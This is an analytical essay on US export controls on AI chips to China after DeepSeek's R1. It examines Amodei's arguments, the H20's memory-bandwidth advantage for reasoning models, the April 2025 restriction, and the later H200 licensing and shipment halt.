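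Amodei could reply that he had asked for stronger controls before R1 made DeepSeek famous. That is only a partial answer because he also told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese AI company for over a year. Anthropic has also accepted some commercial losses. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, said the company stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world in September 2025. None of this shows whether Amodei's argument is correct, but readers can check its published parts whatever his motives. The conflict of interest therefore matters most for figures that only Anthropic had, such as Sonnet's training cost and its internal test results.

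In a footnote to the essay, Amodei corrected his earlier claim in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, an error that had favoured his side. He explained that the reported fleet was a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s.

Another objection concerns the values behind the argument. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summarised the choice as one between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese. This is unkind but points to a weakness, since Amodei says little in the essay about why a handful of American companies should hold so much power. His case rests on the Chinese government's human rights record and its aggression abroad. He also wrote that he wanted to prevent military dominance, not to deny anyone AI's benefits for health and science. He suggested to ChinaTalk that American companies could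 let Chinese users run their models for drug development, for example, and block military uses, which would leave those companies deciding which uses were acceptable.

### Would a lead last, and what would it be for?

In the essay, Amodei suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent because AI can help build better AI. He was much more cautious in the interview a few days later, telling ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years wasn't feasible and that Huawei's chips would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He considered Huawei's catching up almost irrelevant because he expected the decisive period to come by 2030 at the latest.

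China could also steal a leading model, a risk the essay doesn't mention. When his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raised this, Amodei agreed that keeping models from foreign governments for two years would be very hard. By Anthropic's own classification, its security at the time was two or three levels below what this would require. Chip controls would still limit how widely China could use a stolen model, and Amodei argued that using it to develop the next one would be much harder than running it. But a single stolen model could still do a lot of harm.

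Schneider also asked how Amodei could support a contest with China after he and other AI safety researchers had spent years warning about the dangers of a race. Amodei answered that an even race would be the most dangerous kind, because neither country could slow down without falling behind. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead. He admitted this might not work. He didn't expect much from an agreement with China, because he thought the evidence of danger was not yet strong enough to persuade two rival powers to stop.

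In the December 2026 article *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian objects that nobody has decided how large a lead is enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted stricter controls to give the United States enough of a lead to slow down, and got no clear answer. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. If fear of China grows regardless of the evaluations, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent reason not to regulate AI.

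In 2025 Amodei did give a number, two years, but that was the largest lead he thought possible, not one he considered sufficient. In his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes, he wants a lead "as large as possible". Qian's objection applies more strongly to the 2026 essay.

Another critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, which leads other companies to race too. Export controls can't solve this problem, because if American companies use their lead over China to compete with each other, none of it is left for safety. Amodei's answer in 2025 was that American companies, unlike countries, can all be made to follow the same law.

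So far there is one small example of a company using its lead in this way. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. The delay was much shorter than the six months Amodei had imagined.

The United States may also be able to slow down with a smaller lead than Amodei assumed. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, partly by training on their output. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that if American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, so the lead might hardly change. This would make chip controls less essential to the safety argument, though the article also counts China's shortage of chips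 among the reasons the lead would last.

### The premises in late 2026

Amodei was right that the second stage of training could still improve models a lot. Faisal reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared three OpenAI models with almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the second stage. On an index of general ability, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than any of them but scored only 137. More pre-training alone therefore raised the score less than a better second stage did.

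That stage also became expensive, as he predicted. According to SemiAnalysis estimates quoted by Qian, the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute that went to training after pre-training rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026. But Chinese companies did not drop out, and their models were still only about seven months behind on average.

This is surprising because the chip gap has grown. In January 2025 Amodei put DeepSeek's chip count within a factor of two or three of the main American companies'. That probably understated the gap, which he expected to widen. The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that by December 2026 the top American companies had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. If costs fall fourfold a year, a company with a sixteenth of the compute should be two years behind. IFP used a different method and expected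 a lead of 13 months. It estimated that distillation had cut this by about half, which would explain nearly all of the difference between 13 months and the actual seven.

Amodei deliberately took no position on distillation in the essay, but Anthropic has since made distillation central to its case. In 2026 the company said Chinese companies had stayed close because of both distillation and gaps in the export controls. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* still called compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. If IFP is right, chips matter about as much as Amodei said, but controls on chips alone produce only part of the lead he expected from them.

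The forecast that powerful AI would need millions of chips now looks doubtful, at least for training. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. V3's pre-training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 27 times as large. At V3's speed and DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, that run would take 72 million GPU-hours and cost about $144 million. A company with 20,000 H800s could finish it in five months.

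Amodei expected American companies to train models costing billions of dollars each, and he thought a leak of a few tens of thousands of chips was tolerable. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek already had that many H100s and H800s in early 2025. If Kaplan's figures are a good guide, that could be enough to train a model near the 2026 frontier, provided DeepSeek also had Anthropic's methods.

Some models probably needed more. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered most of Anthropic's models but not necessarily the largest, and gave 3 × 10²⁶ operations as an example for one of those. That would cost about $430 million on the same assumptions, still well short of billions.

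However, Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the figures for a finished model leave out most of that research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as research labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power of 0.45. With equal labour, a company with 16 times the research compute would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula shows how a shortage of chips can hold a company back even when it has enough for the final training run.

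Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods are compute-dependent, so companies that can afford only small training runs gain little from copying them. But runs of 10²⁶ operations are not obviously out of Chinese companies' reach, so compute dependence is less of an obstacle than if the frontier required billion-dollar runs.

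Amodei's other forecast, that AI would start to speed up its own development, has partly come true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the increase to AI after allowing for Anthropic's larger supply of research compute. Either way, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas, so its lead could grow. But if its competitors can copy the results within months, it will lose much of that advantage.

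Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the version of the argument in Amodei's essay, which relied on a threshold of millions of chips that China could not reach. It fits better with the versions from RAND, Ball and the Foundation for American Innovation, in which chips matter because they determine how many experiments a country can run and how many people it can serve. It also makes secrecy and protection against distillation more important than they seemed in January 2025, because a company that obtains the best algorithms needs far fewer chips than one that has to discover them.

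## The H20: why reasoning models made it a target and how it was restricted

Amodei, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted the United States to block sales of the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the October 2023 limits, which covered how fast a chip calculates but not how fast it reads its memory. Reasoning models such as R1 write very long answers, for which fast memory often matters more than fast calculation. Eleven weeks after R1's release, the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China.

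### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

Nvidia had samples of the H20 within weeks of the revised rule. On 9 November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie expected mass production to start within a month (*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*).

| | H20 | H800 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | 148 | 989.5 | about 990 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | 15,832 | about 15,800 |
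| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (NVLink, gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |

The H20 and H800 specifications come from *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same memory figures for the H100 as *RollArt* gives for the H800.

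The H20's TPP is 2,368 (148 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits), about half the 4,800 at which a chip needed a licence. If the H20 has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, its performance density is about 2.9, also about half the limit of 5.92. Patel, Nishball and Xie nevertheless described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line", presumably because of the lower thresholds at which exporters had to notify BIS.

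BIS dropped the interconnect limit in 2023, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full NVLink speed, more than twice the H800's. The rule didn't limit memory bandwidth either, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

### Why training and writing need different chips

A chip calculates and fetches data from its memory at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains. Which one is slower depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it reads. The H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (148 trillion divided by 4 trillion). The H800 can perform 295. These two ratios determine which chip is faster at a given task:

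| Operations per byte | What limits the H20 | What limits the H800 | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37 | Memory bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | H20, by 19% |
| 37 to 44 | Computing speed | Memory bandwidth | H20, by less than 19% |
| 44 to 295 | Computing speed | Memory bandwidth | H800, by up to 6.7 times |
| Above 295 | Computing speed | Computing speed | H800, by 6.7 times |

Training usually belongs in the bottom row because the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can use each weight many times after reading it once. The same is true when a finished model processes a user's question.

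Writing an answer is different because the model produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for each one. In a conventional model with 16-bit weights, each weight takes up two bytes and requires a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does only one operation per byte it reads. Companies raise this ratio by generating answers for many users together, using each reading of the weights for all of them. The H20 reaches its computing limit at 37 simultaneous answers, and the H800 at about 295.

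Attention and the mixture-of-experts design both extend the H20's advantage. During attention, the chip must read each answer's earlier text separately, so memory bandwidth remains the limit however many answers it writes at once, and the amount of reading grows with the length of the answer. V3's mixture-of-experts design sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, so an average expert works on only one token in 32. A company would therefore need about 32 times as many simultaneous answers, roughly 1,200 on an H20, before computing speed became the limit for the experts.

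*MegaScale-Infer* (2025), which describes a system for running mixture-of-experts models, fits this analysis. The system's developers built a cluster from H20s and L40S chips, a cheaper Nvidia model, and ran the attention calculations on the H20s and the experts on the L40S chips.

Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that one of Nvidia's new China chips would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. IFP and others later repeated this claim about the H20. The figure is close to the 19 per cent difference in memory bandwidth, so it probably describes tasks limited only by memory bandwidth. For a company serving many short answers at once, the H100 could be several times faster than the H20.

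### How R1 made the H20 more valuable

A chatbot's answer is typically about 500 tokens long, while a reasoning model can write more than 10,000, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026). A switch to reasoning models could therefore multiply the number of tokens written by 20 if users ask as many questions as before. In the paper's measurements, reasoning models spent over 99 per cent of the time writing and the rest reading the question.

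R1 also fit in the memory of a single server with eight H20s. Its 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and such a server has 768 gigabytes, while one with eight H800s or H100s has only 640. Because DeepSeek had published the weights, any Chinese company with H20s could offer R1 to its own customers. IFP cites a Reuters report from February 2025 that H20 orders had jumped as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models.

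Reasoning models also generate a lot of text during training. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, generating the attempts at each problem depends mainly on memory bandwidth, while updating the weights afterwards depends on computing speed.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, compared how well H20s and H800s generate text and adjust weights, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They assumed rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800. For the same money, H20s generated 2.72 times as much text, but H800s did 3.12 times as much weight adjustment. With the price difference removed, an H20 generated text about 95 per cent as fast as an H800 and adjusted weights about 11 per cent as fast.

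With the same budget, a cluster that mixed H20s and H800s trained 1.31 to 1.5 times as fast as a cluster of only one type. This matters for judging H20 sales, because a company that had bought H800s before the ban could use H20s to generate text and free its H800s for the rest of the training. Researchers were already trying this by April 2025, when *StreamRL* (2025) described experiments that linked 128 H800s to 32 H20s in a separate cluster.

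But the H20 is better for only some kinds of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems with long chains of thought, the H20s needed 49 to 79 per cent of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, the H800s needed as little as 53 per cent of the H20s' time, because the model had to read new information at every turn. The H20 is therefore better suited to models like R1 than to AI agents, which take many steps and read the result of each one.

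### Could DeepSeek have trained V3 on H20s?

V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. An H20 has 0.15 times the H800's computing speed, so if both chips achieve the same share of their theoretical speed, the run would take about 18.6 million GPU-hours:

| Cluster | Time for V3's full training run |
|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (what DeepSeek reported) | 57 days |
| 2,048 H20s | about 380 days |
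| 13,700 H20s | 57 days |

At the rental prices that Yan and colleagues used, training V3 on H20s would cost about 2.3 times as much as on H800s.

The assumption of equal efficiency could be wrong in either direction. Yan and colleagues' measurements imply a gap of 8.9 times instead of 6.7, which would raise the time on 2,048 H20s to about 500 days. (They also say that five H20s could not match one H800 in training despite having the same theoretical speed, but by the published specifications it takes nearly seven H20s to equal an H800.) However, their models were much smaller than V3. H20s would also have eased a problem in training V3, whose chips needed about as long to communicate as to calculate. On H20s the calculations would take far longer and NVLink would be more than twice as fast, so communication would rarely hold up the work. But a cluster of 13,700 chips is harder to run than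 one of 2,048.

A model that takes a year to train will be out of date when it is released. But 13,700 H20s is less than half the number SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had or had ordered, and 1 to 2 per cent of the roughly one million reduced-performance chips China reportedly imported in 2024. The 2023 limits made training a model like V3 on legal chips slower and more expensive, but a large company could still do it.

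### The Institute for Progress's case for a ban

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the most detailed case against the H20 in April 2025, just before the restriction became public. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At about $12,000 each, that is 1.33 million chips, which IFP said would more than double China's stock.

IFP argued that the controls were designed when inference mattered little for developing frontier models, and that recent advances had made it critical. China also had no good replacement for the H20. IFP expected Huawei's best chip, the 910C, to have about 60 per cent of the H100's performance at inference, and thought Huawei had parts for only about a million of them. IFP's later article *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares the 910C with the H200, and its percentages imply a computing speed of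 about 750 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. On paper, that makes the 910C about five times as fast as the H20 at calculation but 20 per cent slower at reading memory. A ban on the H20 would hurt Chinese companies mainly in inference, and mainly because Huawei could make so few chips.

IFP noted that the order was over six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips, but H20s compute more slowly than the chips in Colossus. In computing speed, 1.33 million H20s equal about 199,000 H100s, almost exactly one Colossus. In memory bandwidth, they equal nearly 1.6 million H100s, or eight times Colossus. Whether the order was alarming therefore depends on how much of the chips' work is writing text, which was IFP's point.

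IFP recommended two ways to cover such chips permanently. BIS could restrict chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which it already controlled when sold separately, or it could add a limit on memory bandwidth. IFP argued that in the meantime BIS could stop the order under an existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers, and cited the size of the order and evidence about Tencent.

### Did Tencent train a large model on H20s?

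Tencent released the language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. Later that month, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent had trained it on H20s. They based this on the README, the file of instructions published with the model, and on clues in the code.

The code narrows down the hardware. It uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips and a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation. It also enables a form of direct communication between chips that Nvidia officially limits to data-centre products. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that the code alone could not identify the chip, since an A100, an H100 and an H20 would all fit.

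Their case for the H20 in particular depends on the README, where they said Tencent explicitly named it as the training chip. A copy kept by the software directory Ecosyste.ms doesn't support this. Tencent mentions the H20 in instructions for fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model for a particular use), which it says takes at least 32 chips with one method and 8 with another. For running the model, it recommends 16 "H800 or H20" chips. Tencent clearly had H20s and had tested the model on them, but it could have done the main training on H800s, A100s or a mixture. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), Tencent's technical report, describes the main training at length without naming the chips.

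IFP noted that the instructions covered only fine-tuning, but thought Tencent had probably trained the model on an illegally large cluster of H20s. According to the formula in the technical report, training a model with 52 billion active parameters on 7 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly the same as for V3. IFP calculated that a cluster small enough to be legal, with fewer than 2,700 H20s, would have needed four to nine months. It considered this implausibly long because DeepSeek had trained V3 in under two months.

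That calculation is less certain than it looks. In a footnote, IFP gives the range as 67 to 151 days, or two to five months. The shorter times match a cluster of about 4,550 H20s, the legal limit under a different reading of the rule. Even nine months would have been possible, because Nvidia was due to start mass production of the H20 about 11 months before Hunyuan-Large came out. IFP's inference holds only if Tencent used H20s for the main training, was in a hurry and was subject to the stricter reading of the law, none of which is certain.

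Gupta and colleagues saw the evidence as a sign that better software makes limits on hardware futile, while IFP saw the same evidence as a reason to extend the limits to the H20. The two groups would still disagree even if Tencent confirmed which chips it had used. Gupta and colleagues also understated the handicap that Tencent would have had to overcome. They wrote that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its computing speed is only 15 per cent of the H100's.

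### Was DeepSeek's cluster a "supercomputer"?

US regulations define a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and can perform at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 in single precision (32-bit numbers). IFP thought V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s probably exceeded the single-precision threshold.

The answer depends on what counts as a 32-bit operation. Nvidia's chips can process ordinary 32-bit numbers, but they are much faster with a format called TF32, which rounds 32-bit inputs before multiplying them. IFP counted TF32, while the House Select Committee's threshold for the H20 matches the chip's speed with ordinary 32-bit numbers.

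| Way of counting | H20s needed to reach 200 petaflops | Speed of 2,048 H800s | Supercomputer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit numbers | about 4,550 | 123 to 137 petaflops | No |
| TF32 | about 2,700 | about 1,010 petaflops | Yes |

The range in the first row is based on two published speeds for the H100 and assumes that the H800 is as fast. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) gives 60 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia's specifications give 67 trillion. The TF32 figure assumes that the H800, like the H20, is half as fast with TF32 as with 16-bit numbers.

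DeepSeek's cluster is either about a third below the limit or five times above it, depending on whether TF32 counts as single precision. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit) petaflops" and doesn't mention TF32. Excluding TF32 seems more natural, because TF32 is less precise than single precision. But the definition also refers to the maximum theoretical capacity, which gives IFP some basis for using the fastest format available.

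The size of the building probably doesn't matter, because DeepSeek's cluster had 256 servers and IFP estimated that 338 would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet, including the space between racks.

Even if the cluster was a supercomputer, that alone wouldn't make the sale illegal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, exporters need a licence when they have "knowledge" that their goods will go into one. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. But there is no public record of what the sellers of DeepSeek's H800s knew, so IFP's claim that the cluster was "likely in breach" is too strong.

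The size of the 2025 order was a better argument. To keep 1.33 million H20s below IFP's limit, the three buyers would have had to divide them among almost 500 clusters, or about 290 under the higher limit of 4,550 chips. IFP thought companies were unlikely to do this because large clusters are more efficient. That is true of training, but the H20's main use is inference, and a single server can run R1. The buyers therefore had less reason to link thousands of H20s than thousands of H100s, though they might still have put them in the same building for convenience.

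### The restriction of April 2025

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the company would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would apply indefinitely. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reported the news on 15 April, when Nvidia disclosed it to investors. It was unclear whether the government would grant any licences.

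According to NVIDIA, the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This was a significant change, because the 2023 limits had not included either. The requirement applied to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or a parent company in any of them. The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one.

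BIS restricted the H20 without publishing a new rule. In *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, the law firm Miller & Chevalier thought BIS had probably sent "is informed" letters to Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. In such a letter, BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain sales because they carry an unacceptable risk. The firm suggested that BIS chose this method to act quickly and prevent stockpiling. Chinese companies had stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before BIS restricted it in 2024.

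Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy. The final charge was $4.5 billion, according to its quarterly results. Nvidia still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, nearly all before the restriction, so Chinese companies received a large number of chips in the weeks after R1's release.

### How far DeepSeek caused it

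The official reason doesn't mention DeepSeek. Because the letters are private, Nvidia's short description is the main public account of the government's reasoning. The evidence that R1 led to the restriction is therefore circumstantial.

The government notified Nvidia of the H20 restriction on 9 April, one day after a House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". The House Select Committee was also investigating DeepSeek, and published its report on 16 April. Neither inquiry necessarily influenced the decision, which the government must have been preparing before the hearing. There were signs that the restriction might not go ahead. IFP cites an NPR report, also from 9 April, that the Trump administration had backed off a crackdown on the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

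If Reuters was right that companies ordered more H20s to run DeepSeek's models, R1 also contributed directly to the $16 billion order. An order of that size made the supercomputer argument much easier to make, which would link DeepSeek to the official reason for the restriction even though the government didn't name DeepSeek.

The technical criteria also suggest that officials had accepted the argument about inference. The regulations define a supercomputer by its computing speed, which is the H20's weakness. If supercomputers had been the only concern, a speed limit would have been the obvious choice. The government instead chose memory and interconnect bandwidth, which make the H20 good at running reasoning models. Both are also useful in scientific supercomputers, so the choice isn't proof, but it fits the argument about inference better than it fits the legal definition.

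But the H20 was already a likely target before R1. In November 2024, Gupta and colleagues described it as the next chip the United States might restrict. OpenAI had released o1 that September, so officials could have learned from an American model that inference was becoming more important. BIS had also revised its rules the last time Nvidia designed a chip to fit just inside them. Miller & Chevalier's account suggests that the restriction also applied to AMD, and so targeted a type of chip, not just DeepSeek's supplier.

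R1 probably brought the restriction forward, by increasing demand for the H20 and by showing that a Chinese company could make a reasoning model worth running on it. Without R1, the US government would probably still have restricted the chip eventually. But its commitment to the restriction was weak, and in July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again.

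## US policy after April 2025: renewed sales, then limits on remote access

When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it seemed to agree with those who saw R1 as a reason to tighten the controls. Within four months it had dropped a second set of controls and begun licensing H20 sales, and in December it offered China the much faster H200. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again by restricting the renting of chips abroad. Officials rarely mentioned DeepSeek when they explained these decisions, and trade negotiations influenced several of them.

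### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule would have divided countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allied countries could have bought unlimited AI chips, while BIS would have refused nearly all sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country would have had a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

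BIS said the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged relations with other countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). These reasons concern American companies and friendly governments, not DeepSeek. They resemble the objections the American Action Forum had raised.

Dropping the rule still helped Chinese companies, because it would have made it harder for them to rent chips. The rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, and BIS would have presumed that some computing services for Chinese companies led to an unlicensed export of such weights. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) points out that dropping the rule reopened this gap. A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could apparently still rent one in Malaysia.

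BIS kept its older controls on chip sales to China. It warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could lead to penalties if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). It also warned that using Huawei's AI chips in any country risked breaking US export rules.

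### The return of the H20

In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised to license H20 sales to China again. The government issued the licences in August, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology. The idea is that AI developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's takes time and money, so companies that can still buy from Nvidia have a reason to stay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long made the same case. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia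 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

Opponents in Congress cited DeepSeek in the House Select Committee's July letter, which made the unproven claim that H20s had enabled R1. A better argument would have been that H20s are useful for running R1 and similar models.

Sacks could have made his argument before R1, and the reason Lutnick gave was unrelated to AI. He linked the H20 licences to a trade agreement under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets. The reversal therefore isn't good evidence that officials had changed their minds about what R1 meant.

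Nvidia's H20 sales didn't recover. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter ending in October 2025, down from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the April restriction began.

### The H200 offer

In December 2025 Trump announced that he had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, which Nvidia had never been free to sell to China, and it has more and faster memory.

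The effect on the gap between the chips available in China and in the United States can be calculated from the TPP figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which remained off-limits to China:

| Best Nvidia chip China may buy | TPP | B200's advantage | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 15 times | 23 times |
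| H200 | 15,832 | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |

The H200 computes 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only about 20 per cent faster, so it narrows the gap in computing speed much more than the gap in memory bandwidth. Chinese companies that had been running reasoning models on H20s would gain most in training, the task for which the H20 was worst. These figures are for single chips, so the effect on China's total computing power depends on how many H200s it gets.

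BIS put the new policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Its rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 2023 limit of 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just below the new ceiling.

To qualify for this review, exporters had to meet several conditions:

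- Sales to China could not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples of the chips before export.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

The conditions on supply address Allen's argument that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so these companies could apply to import H200s into China but were unlikely to get a licence to buy them for a site in Malaysia, for example.

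The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collected its 25 per cent share of export sales as an import tariff. Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, therefore had to enter the United States before going on to China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reports that this detour made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips.

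Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Democrats in Congress called the change a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy (Deccan Chronicle, *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*, 2026). Republicans were divided. Later that month, the Republican Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek, which is the clearest case of an opponent using DeepSeek's record in the 2026 debate over chip sales.

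### Why few H200s reached China

China's government gave companies mixed signals about whether they could buy the H200. In January, the press reported that officials would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university research, but also that they had told the largest companies to prepare orders. Nvidia received its first US licence for a small number of chips in February but had not yet earned anything from it, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*.

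By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). If all ten had bought their full allowance, they would have had 750,000 chips, with about five times the total computing speed of the million or so reduced-performance chips that China reportedly imported in 2024, even if all of those were H20s. Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that Beijing was holding back purchases to keep investment focused on its own industry. One of Reuters' sources said that unspecified changes on the American side had also played a part.

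The United States then licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. By then, each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which didn't have the electricity to run them.

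In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China for the quarter ending on 25 October, which would pay for only 120,000 chips at $20,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted some of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or that figure may be too high.

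On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Financial Express notes that Nvidia didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Kress's statement covers both the H20 and the H200, since both are Hopper chips. The January 2026 licensing policy did not change, so at the start of December 2026 Nvidia could apply to sell both chips but, going by its last announcement, was shipping neither.

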